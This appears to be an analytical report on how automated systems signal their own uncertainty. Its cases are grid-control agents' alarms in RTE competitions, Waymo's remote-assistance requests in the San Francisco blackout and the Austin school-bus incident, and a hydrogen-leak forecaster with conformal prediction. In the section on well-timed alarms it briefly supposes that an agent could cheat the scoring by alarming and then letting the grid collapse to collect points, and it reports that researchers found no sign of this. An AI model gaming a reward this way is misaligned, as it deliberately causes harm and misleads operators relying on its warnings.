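Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina before four of its eight. Alarms sent at random times would have done much worse. At Xd_silly's average rate of 0.63 alarms a day, random alarms would have landed in the valid period before a given blackout about 2 per cent of the time. Even an agent that used its whole alarm budget at random would have managed only about 5 per cent. The alarms therefore carried information about when the grid was in danger.

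The agents did badly on location. Going by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms, Xd_silly's in June, earned full credit for the area. Picking one area at random would have been right about three times in nine. Some of the other eight may have named several areas, which RTE's training reward treats like a wrong answer because the operator wouldn't know where to look.

In six of the seven missed failures, the agent did send an alarm, but only 10 minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. Marot and colleagues report that late alarms often came right after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line. In such cases the agent could hardly have done better under these rules. If a line fails at a random moment and the grid collapses 10 minutes later, there is no sign of the collapse 35 minutes beforehand.

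The seventh miss came in the first January week, when SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had no budget left for another. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its usual layout. Marot and colleagues suspect that it was choosing each action for its immediate effect, with no plan. Xd_silly came within 19 steps of completing the same week and still had enough budget for a valid alarm when it failed.

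Even some of the well-timed alarms were partly luck. In two of the weeks, both agents sent their last alarm at about the ideal moment, but they had run out of budget and would probably have sent another one later. The rules also made it possible for an agent to cheat by sending an alarm and then letting the grid collapse on schedule to collect the points. Marot and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it.

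The alarms also decided the order of the leaderboard. Xd_silly finished with 57.5 points and SupremaciaChina with 47.6, and nearly two thirds of that gap came from the alarm score. If Xd_silly had run the grid equally well but never sent an alarm, it would have scored about 42 and finished third. The weekly alarm scores average 55 for Xd_silly and 41 for SupremaciaChina, but the leaderboard lists 52 and 31. Marot and colleagues do not explain the difference.

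### Needless alarms

The competition results are much more informative about missed failures than about needless alarms, because a needless alarm carried no penalty beyond the budget it used. Xd_silly kept the grid running for about 132 days in total and sent 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 alarms. It gave valid warning of five blackouts, so it sent roughly 17 alarms for each one. SupremaciaChina sent 0.78 alarms a day, and roughly 26 for each blackout it validly warned of.

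Whether 17 is too many depends on how much a check costs compared with a missed error. In the earlier example of the dispatcher, a missed error cost eight times as much as a check, and at that ratio she would do better to ignore these alarms. If a blackout costs more than 17 times as much as a study of the grid, as it surely does, and the study would prevent it, she should respond to every alarm. But this calculation assumes that she still takes the alarms seriously after 16 false ones.

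An alarm could be justified even if no blackout followed. An agent that sends an alarm whenever it has a 50 per cent chance of failing should avoid a blackout after half of its alarms. An evaluator would need the probability behind each alarm to tell good warnings from bad ones, but the competition did not ask agents to report it.

The budget also means that the same level of danger can justify an alarm at one time and silence at another. When the budget is full, an agent gains nothing by staying silent, because the budget cannot rise above 3, so it may as well send an alarm at the slightest doubt. With one unit left, sending an alarm prevents the agent from sending another for 16 hours, so it should send one only if a blackout in the next hour is more likely than one it could have warned of during those 16 hours. An operator who sees only the alarms cannot tell whether a quiet agent is confident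 or has run out of budget. SupremaciaChina had a budget below 1 for 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for Xd_silly.

### How the agents decided to send an alarm

Xd_silly based its alarms on planning. A neural network quickly estimated how each possible action would change the spare capacity on the lines. The agent used these estimates to search for sequences of up to four actions, one per step, and then checked the most promising ones in the simulator. It sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload, and it then waited at least three steps before sending another. The search ignored uncertainty about what would happen over those four steps.

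At each step, SupremaciaChina tried actions from a prepared list and chose the best one for that step, without planning ahead. Its alarms came partly from fixed rules, which checked for overloads and disconnected lines and left at least five steps between alarms. A separate trained model estimated, as a percentage, how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment, and the agent could send one when the figure passed 70 per cent. This figure is a computed uncertainty. On practice scenarios, adding the model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points. Marot and colleagues do not report whether the percentages were calibrated.

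The third-placed team also based its alarms on planning. Its agent chose actions by exploring a tree of possible futures, and the same tree helped it identify critical situations early (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Its alarm score of 29.6 was close to the runner-up's, though, so planning did not guarantee better warnings.

### Why a better agent is harder to warn about

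After the competition, Marot and colleagues tested a simple alarm rule on two agents. One never acted, and the other was a capable agent that used many simulations to find corrective actions. The rule sent an alarm whenever one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. Each of the 24 scenarios lasted a month, and neither agent completed any of them, so every scenario ended in a failure that the rule could have warned of.

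| Alarm rule | Passive agent: valid alarms | Capable agent: valid alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected line and overload | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, with look-ahead | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The second rule added a look-ahead. It simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, and sent an alarm if any of these losses would push a line over a set limit and there had been no recent alarm. It could therefore warn of a sudden collapse before the opponent struck. The passive agent went from 14 valid alarms to 21, and the capable one from 10 to 13. With so few scenarios, the gap between the agents under the first rule could easily be chance, but the gap under the second probably is not.

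The passive agent has the best warning record in the study, 21 out of 24, but it is unsuitable for running a grid. Its failures are easy to predict because it does nothing to avoid them. If one line is out and another is overloaded, collapse is nearly certain. A capable agent often solves this problem, so the alarm is needless and uses up budget. The capable agent's remaining failures have more complicated causes, which the rule does not check for.

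An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a grid gets into danger 100 times and the rule detects 80 of these problems. The passive agent fails all 100 times, so the rule predicts 80 per cent of its failures with no needless alarms. The capable agent solves 70 of the 80 detectable problems and none of the other 20, so it fails 30 times. The rule predicts only 10 of those failures, and 70 of its 80 alarms are needless. Its warnings have gone from excellent to poor only because the agent has improved.

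A warning system therefore has to consider the agent's abilities as well as the state of the grid. Xd_silly's method partly did this, because it sent an alarm only after its own search had failed. It gave valid alarms for five of its eight failures, a higher rate than the capable agent's 13 of 24, but the agents and scenarios were different, and eight failures are too few for a firm comparison. Marot and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the agent's failures. Such a model would need retraining whenever the agent improved, because the improved agent would fail in different situations.

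### From alarms to alerts

The 2022 competition focused on a low-carbon energy mix. Warnings returned in 2023 without the hardest part of the 2021 rules, which was guessing when a blackout would happen. The agent instead raises an alert for a particular line, meaning that if the line failed now, the agent might not be able to keep the grid running for the next hour. Such a warning can be right even if nobody can know when the line will fail.

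RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* sets out a reward for training agents on this task. Whenever the opponent cuts a line, the software checks whether there was an alert for it and waits 12 steps, or one hour, to see what happens. By default the agent then receives these points:

| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

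Let p be the chance of a blackout if the line fails. The expected reward for an alert is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and for silence it is (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. The alert is better when p is above one in seven, or about 14 per cent. This threshold is the same every day, whereas under the budget it depended on how many alarms the agent had recently sent. The agent now loses points directly for needless alerts. Each attack also tests the agent's self-report, even if the grid survives, so a week can give several results instead of at most one.

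An alert shows only whether the agent's estimate of the risk is above or below one in seven. A dispatcher responsible for a hospital's power supply might want to know about a risk of 2 per cent, and she would need to see the estimate itself to do so.

The 2023 grid was also larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines, and the agent could act in three zones at once. RTE (2023) based 60 per cent of the total score on grid operation, 25 per cent on the alerts and 15 per cent on renewable energy use. The official alert score may use different point values from the training reward. Artelys, a French company that develops software for grid operators, published the top three entrants' scores in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper about its own entry.

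| Entrant | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

On these figures, Artelys won because of its alerts. The second entrant ran the grid slightly better and used more renewable energy, but Artelys scored three points more on alerts and finished 0.85 points ahead. Van der Sar and colleagues rank a team they call LJN first and Artelys second, so there is some doubt about which team won.

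An alert score of 61 is hard to interpret. It isn't comparable with the 52 that Xd_silly scored in 2021, because the grid, the rules and the scale had all changed. Artelys does not report how many failures its agent predicted, how many it missed or how many of its alerts were unnecessary. An agent could score well by judging correctly which lines were dangerous, or by surviving nearly every attack and raising no alerts.

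Later results suggest that an agent's alert score depends partly on survival. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, an undated web article, reports tests of three versions of an agent on 208 week-long scenarios from the 2023 data. The version that completed 135 weeks had an alert score of 35, and the two that completed 149 and 150 scored 43 and 45. The article describes modules for switching, reconnecting lines and adjusting generation, but none for deciding when to raise an alert. Three versions of one agent are limited evidence, but the results are consistent with the score rising as the agent gets better at its main task, whether or not it gets better at recognising its limits.

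The 2023 competition had a second track that could have tested warnings under distribution shift, but its score left out the alerts. Entrants trained their agents on a simple simulator, and the organisers then ran them on a more realistic one. The Artelys agent's score fell from 66.2 to 61.7, and retraining raised it to 63.3. Under this scoring, an agent's alerts could have become useless while its score fell only slightly.

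More recent work has focused mainly on running the grid. Van der Sar and colleagues list timely alerts among the challenges the competitions introduced, but their experiments compare ways to choose actions, describe the grid to the agent and reward it for keeping the grid stable.

### The missing operator

No human operators took part in the 2021 competition. The attention budget stood in for them. An alarm had no effect on the simulated grid, and the agent kept running it alone until the blackout. The results therefore don't show whether a dispatcher could have prevented the blackout with 35 minutes' notice and an alarm that probably named the wrong area.

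The budget is also a very simple model of a person. Every alarm lowers it by one unit, although Marot and colleagues argue that a useful warning should strengthen an operator's relationship with an agent and a needless one should weaken it. Attention recovers at the same rate on a quiet night and during a storm, whereas real operators probably have the least attention to spare when several things go wrong at once. The people who help robotaxis remotely face the same difficulty.

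Marot and colleagues judged that the two best agents were not yet trustworthy enough, because their alarms were poorly located and took too little account of the budget. They based this judgment on the agents' records alone. Real operators might not respond to the alarms as intended, just as people largely ignored the reliability indicator in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment. A direct test would be to give dispatchers the same simulated weeks with and without the alarms and count the blackouts.

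Such warnings have also been slow to reach working tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from RTE and the grid operator TenneT, cites the alarm work as a way to keep operators involved. It also examines GridOptions, a tool already used in a control room, and concludes that the tool still needs estimates of its uncertainty and reliability.

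## Robotaxis that ask a person when unsure

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has staff on duty at all hours to answer questions from its cars, whereas nobody answered the alarms in the grid competition. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane or a dark traffic light, it can ask a remote assistant for advice. The question is a self-report of uncertainty, and answering it takes some of the assistant's time. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many answers came too late. About three weeks later, in Austin, an assistant gave a car a wrong answer.

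### How a car asks, and who decides

Ryan McNamara, who runs Waymo's operations, described the process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. Assistants don't watch the cars or steer them. The car's software sends a request, and the system passes it to an available assistant trained for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others are about finding a path around an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits, and advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds".

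The car also decides whether to follow the advice. McNamara points to a video in which an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

Other companies have similar arrangements. According to Motional's reply to Markey, a Motional car stops and sends its assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. Kirchhof and colleagues want language-model agents to give a similar explanation, laying out the options as well as the doubt. Unlike the others, Tesla lets its assistants drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

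A request doesn't necessarily mean that the car would have made a mistake. McNamara writes that a Waymo car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone answers. However, Waymo explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state, that when a car asks for confirmation at a dark traffic light, it waits until an assistant has handled the request. The car blocks the road if the assistant is slow.

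### What the companies do not publish

None of the data needed to judge whether the cars ask at the right moments is public. An evaluator would need to know how confident the car was in each case, what it would have done without advice, and whether that would have been right. The evaluator would also need cases in which the car did not ask, because those include the errors it did not detect.

In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles call on remote assistants, and how often the human input changes the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to say how often assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry. McNamara called the figures trade secrets. He also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and wrote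 that requests per mile had fallen materially.

The argument about raw numbers is reasonable, since a simple count would mix routine confirmations with cases of serious doubt. But it doesn't apply to the other half of Markey's question, the share of requests in which a person changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, though it would show how often asking made a difference. The level of doubt at which a car asks is also unknown outside the company.

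Waymo has been more open about staffing. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The ratio has probably changed, because the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

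These figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars get advice. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars made 400,000 trips a week at the time, so the limit is about 3.5 answers per trip. The real number must be lower, and could be half the limit or a hundredth of it.

Waymo paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. The audit included a visit of several days to one of the programme's centres, and McNamara reports that the programme met the industry's guidelines. Because the audit covered training and procedures, it is useful evidence about the people who answer the cars' requests, but a company could pass such an audit even if its cars asked for help at the wrong moments.

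### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Early in the blackout they mostly did so without trouble. By the evening more of them were sending requests for confirmation, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout.

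The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and had the cars pull over.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that the city counted over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and at least 63 cases where people had to retrieve cars by hand. The city also counted at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

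The figure of 1,500 probably counts stoppages, not separate cars. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. ABC7 News reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about two per car and about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may have had other causes, such as traffic.

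Emergency staff trying to get the cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo's explanation is plausible, but a backlog may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and a car with no connection can't receive an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the cars might have rejected the advice, or that the company might have sorted and assigned requests poorly. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The order of the answers matters in such a jam, because a car at the back can't move until someone has helped the car in front.

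Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here, because the software is designed to make a car wait for an answer, and whether that is a good design depends on how many people are available to answer.

### Why the requests arrived together

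On an ordinary day, robotaxis are uncertain for mostly unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van blocking a lane in Phoenix or a cyclist doing something odd in Los Angeles. A blackout can make hundreds of them uncertain at once for the same reason.

Suppose N cars each have a probability p of sending a request in a given minute, and that any two cars' requests have a correlation of ρ. The average number of requests is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance is

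Np(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 cars each have a 2 per cent chance of asking for help in a given minute (both figures are invented), they make an average of 20 requests a minute. If the cars' doubts are independent, the standard deviation is 4.4, and a minute with more than 40 requests is very rare. If the correlation between cars is only 0.1, the standard deviation is 44, and minutes with more than 100 requests are common enough to plan for. You could not detect the difference from a single car's record. Even if every car were perfectly calibrated and asked exactly as often as it should, the requests could still overwhelm the people who answer them.

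If each request takes 30 seconds and all 70 assistants are free and able to answer, they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 requests arrive at once, the last car waits about seven minutes. The wait would be a little over two minutes at 10 seconds per request, and about 14 minutes at a full minute per request. The 70 assistants also serve Waymo's other cities, and each can answer only the types of request they have trained for, so the real capacity for dark traffic lights was probably smaller. The staffing figure also dates from two months after the blackout.

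The problem gets worse if it lasts, because a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark light. Suppose the 1,000 cars each drive for two minutes between dark lights and ask at every one. Assistants release 140 cars a minute, so only about 280 are moving at any time. The other 720 wait for about five minutes each.

Keeping all the cars moving would take about 500 answers a minute, which would require more than three times as many staff. The queue would also disappear if the cars asked for help at fewer than about 28 per cent of the dark traffic lights. In this example, cutting unnecessary requests would cost much less than hiring.

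It would also help if a car took the length of the queue into account. As with the dispatcher's checks, the level of doubt that justifies a request depends on the burden it creates, which here is the wait. If the advice is always right and each second of waiting is equally harmful, that level rises in proportion to the wait. A car that rightly asks at 1 per cent doubt when answers take 10 seconds should then ask only above 42 per cent when they take seven minutes. Nobody would want a car to cross an intersection with 40 per cent doubt, so it also needs a third option, such as turning off the road or parking. The attention budget in the grid competition would not have prevented a jam, because it limited how often a single agent could send alarms, and a thousand cars can cause a jam by asking one question each.

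A car also needs something safe to do if nobody answers. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection, according to McNamara. A long queue is different because the connection works and the car has reason to expect an answer.

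Smith argues that this affects how regulators should classify the cars. If a system keeps driving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits, it meets the definition of level 4 automation, which needs no human to take over. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks level 3, which requires a human to be available, is arguably the better description.

### Waymo's remedy

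At the hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It said it had adjusted the driving software, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency. It declined to tell the city how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

The main change to the software gives the cars information about power outages, so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. The software change suits the problem well because the cars all lacked the same fact, that the power was out across the district. Waymo can send that fact to all of them at once instead of having assistants confirm it hundreds of times.

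Whether the change makes the cars safer at dark traffic lights depends on how often assistants corrected them. If assistants almost never told a car to stay put, Waymo loses little by dropping the requests. If they caught a mistake once in every hundred requests, some of those mistakes will now happen on the road. Waymo could settle this by releasing the share of requests in which a person changed the car's plan, a figure Markey asked for.

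If the shared outage data is wrong or out of date, many cars will be overconfident at the same time, and they won't send the requests that would alert someone to the problem. A blackout is also a fairly mild test compared with an earthquake, which could damage roads, power lines and mobile networks at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman called on regulators to demand proof that Waymo could cope with an earthquake.

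### A school bus in Austin

The assistants in San Francisco were too slow. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an assistant gave a wrong answer to a good question from a Waymo car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It published the account in March and says it is preliminary and subject to change.

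Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a request that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth vehicle went by. A human assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

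The request was almost ideal as a self-report. The car stopped when it should have and asked about the fact that determined what it should do next. The request failed because the person who answered it was wrong. Unlike the dispatcher's checks in the earlier example, a real check can miss an error or, as here, create one.

Markey's report cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, because that safeguard is weakest in cases like this one. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but this car asked about the bus because it was not sure what it was looking at, so it had less basis for overruling the assistant.

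It may still have had some basis. Let p be the car's own estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active, and let e be the chance that an assistant gives the wrong answer. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

p · e / [p · e + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

Assume that assistants are wrong 2 per cent of the time.

| Car's estimate before asking | Chance the signals are active after a "No" |
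|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

A car that started at 50 per cent could reasonably rely on the answer, although 2 per cent is still a lot when children may be crossing. If it started at 90 per cent, it should have stayed where it was and asked someone else. The NTSB does not report the Waymo car's estimate or how the car weighed it against the answer. The calculation works only if the estimate is calibrated. A car that estimates 90 per cent when the correct figure is 50 would wait unnecessarily behind parked buses.

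A second opinion would help most if the two human assistants made mistakes independently. If both look at the same unclear picture, they are more likely to both be wrong than if their mistakes were independent.

Markey also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated images. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The typical one-way delay to Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past. The assistant may have misread the image, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to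 take 12 to 24 months.

### Mistakes without a request

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before that morning, but for a different reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo traced the fault to an August 2025 software release. A car would stop for a bus, then drive on to clear the road when its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025.

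According to Waymo, these cars drove on because of a faulty conclusion, not bad advice from an assistant. More assistants would not have helped, since an assistant can only correct a car that requests help. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in such events. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses have cameras, while Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. Scoring a car's self-reports requires such outside evidence, because the record would otherwise omit errors the car didn't detect.

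The update did not end the problem. In November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. A query is an investigation, not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If so, later changes may have fixed the problem.

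Koopman reports Waymo's position that its cars were already better than human drivers around school buses, but roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Waymo's published record on crashes overall is strong, with McNamara citing 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over the first 127 million driverless miles. This suggests that the cars usually drive safely, but it is little evidence of whether they recognise when they are about to go wrong.

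Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He also plans a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance, according to a press release from his office.

In late November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. In one, cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to by hand. In the other, cars had entered closed freeway lanes, with 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November and no collisions. Rivers reports that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now to fix the second problem. The company loses trips this way, but the fix works even if a car cannot detect that a lane is closed.

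## A hydrogen leak predictor that computes its own uncertainty

Ships that run on compressed hydrogen refuel from a shore terminal, which is called bunkering. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, burns in air at any concentration from 4 to 75 per cent, and can collect in the small room where the ship's tank connects to its pipes. Sensors show the operator how much hydrogen is in that room now, but not how much there will be in a minute. A detailed simulation could forecast that, but takes hours to run.

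Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, built a model that forecasts in seconds how leaked hydrogen will spread and computes an uncertainty range around the forecast. This range is more useful to an operator than an alarm or a robotaxi's request for help because it shows how far off the forecast might be.

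### From sensor readings to a range

The predictor works in two stages. When any of 29 sensors reads more than 0.9 per cent hydrogen, seven small neural networks start estimating how fast the gas is leaking. Their inputs are three consecutive readings from every sensor, plus 15 summary figures such as how many sensors have detected gas and how fast the highest reading is rising. After ten seconds, the system averages the seven estimates and uses the result as the leak rate for the rest of the incident.

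The second stage takes this leak rate, the time and the three coordinates of a point in the room, and forecasts the concentration there, even if the point has no sensor. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats similar inputs as having related outcomes. Researchers have to search for signs of doubt inside a language model, but a Gaussian process calculates a variance with every forecast. In the simplest case, with one noise-free measurement at distance d from the new point, the variance is

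s²(1 − ρ²), with ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

Here s² is the variance without any data, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two points falls with distance. The variance is zero at the measured point. The standard deviation is about 80 per cent of its maximum at distance ℓ and almost at its maximum at 3ℓ. Distance is measured across all five inputs, so a leak much faster than any in the data is far from them all. The hydrogen model sums 12 terms of this kind, each more elaborate than this one.

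This variance reflects ignorance, and the model adds a second part for noise. Flehmig and colleagues tried two noise distributions. With a bell curve fitted to the logarithm of the concentration, the average error was 2.1 percentage points of hydrogen, but the 95 per cent ranges were too narrow and often missed the measured value in fast leaks. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100 per cent, cut the average error only slightly, to 1.8 points, but improved the logarithmic score from 12.7 to −1.5. (The score can fall below zero here because it uses probability densities, which can exceed one.)

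### How often the range was right

The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released into a channel 5.8 metres long. Flehmig and colleagues held back four experiments, with 14,694 readings, to test the final model.

| Label on the range | Readings inside it | Average width, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
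| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

Flehmig and colleagues call these ranges well calibrated and slightly conservative. That is a generous description of the 50 per cent range, which contains 88 per cent of the readings and is therefore much wider than it should be. They argue that excess caution is better than overconfidence in a safety application, which is reasonable, but the ranges stop being cautious at the highest confidence levels. About 150 readings fell outside the 95 per cent range, and about 100 of those also fell outside the 99 per cent range, which is 30 per cent wider, so most of the misses were large. The study does not report which leaks they came from.

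The study also provides little evidence about forecasts made when an operator most needs a warning, before hydrogen reaches the 4 per cent concentration at which it can burn. The readings averaged 10 per cent, and the study doesn't report coverage separately for lower ones. Four experiments are a small sample, however many readings each one produced.

### The fastest leaks

The neural networks' average error was 0.052 grams per second, but they severely underestimated leaks above 1.0 gram per second, which were rare in the data. For these leaks, the second stage then forecasts too little hydrogen, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the system underestimates the hazard when the leak is most severe.

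The range may not warn the operator of this. If the true rate is 1.2 and the networks estimate 0.6, the Gaussian process calculates the range for a moderate leak, where it has plenty of data and therefore little doubt. The total variance of the concentration c, when the leak rate m is uncertain, is

Var(c) = E[Var(c | m)] + Var(E[c | m])

The first term is the average variance when the leak rate is known, and the second is the extra variance from not knowing it. The second stage treats its single estimate of the leak rate m as exact, so the displayed range leaves out the second term. The coverage test appears to have used the true leak rates, which would leave out that term too. With estimated rates, the forecast's average error rose from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, and the study doesn't report coverage for that case.

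Disagreement among the seven networks could serve as a separate warning, but Flehmig and colleagues do not report whether the networks disagreed more on the leaks they underestimated. The design also includes a check for faulty sensor data and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but the team has not built either yet. They do not claim that the trained model would work on a ship, where ventilation and obstacles would change how the gas spreads.

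### Conformal prediction with 99 past errors

The width of the hydrogen ranges depends on assumptions about noise and about how similar two leaks are. Conformal prediction needs neither, because it sets the width from past errors. With 99 of them, it works like this:

1. Train a model, then collect 99 further cases with known outcomes.
2. Calculate how far off the forecast was in each case, ignoring the direction.
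3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Call it q.
4. For the next case, report the forecast plus or minus q.

For example, if the 90th smallest error is 3 percentage points of hydrogen, a forecast of 5 per cent becomes a range of 2 to 8 per cent.

This range has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the next outcome, provided that the 100 cases, past and new, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the outcome. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a less accurate model gets a wider range.

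For n past errors and an allowed miss rate α, the error to pick is number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof, and also shows that coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. When k is larger than n, the range has to be infinitely wide. A 99.9 per cent range therefore needs at least 999 past errors.

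That is far fewer than the 2,995 faultless recommendations needed to check a claim of 99.9 per cent, but the guarantee is weaker. As *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains, the probability is an average over possible sets of past cases as well as the next case. One set of 99 errors might give 87 per cent coverage and another 93. An engineer again needs 2,995 cases to be 95 per cent confident that a range based on the largest past error has at least 99.9 per cent coverage.

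Exchangeability also affects what counts as a case. Thousands of readings from one leak resemble each other more than they resemble readings from the next leak. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured the effect on jet-engine data in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. When they drew the past errors from random readings instead of whole engines the model had never seen, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the ranges looked more precise. If each hydrogen leak counts as one case, a 95 per cent conformal range needs at least 19 held-out leaks.

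### When an average of 90 per cent hides the failures

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage across all cases. If one case in 100 is dangerous and the range misses every such case, average coverage falls by at most one percentage point, and slightly wider ranges in ordinary cases can make up for the drop.

Forecasts of British electricity prices show nearly the same pattern. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested forecasts for all 8,759 hours of 2025. A neural network's ranges, meant to contain the price 90 per cent of the time, did so in 89.5 per cent of hours. Correcting the ranges with conformal prediction, updated every day from the previous two months' errors, raised this to 90.0 per cent. But in the 52 hours when the price was above £200 per megawatt-hour, the ranges contained it only six times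 before the correction and ten times after it.

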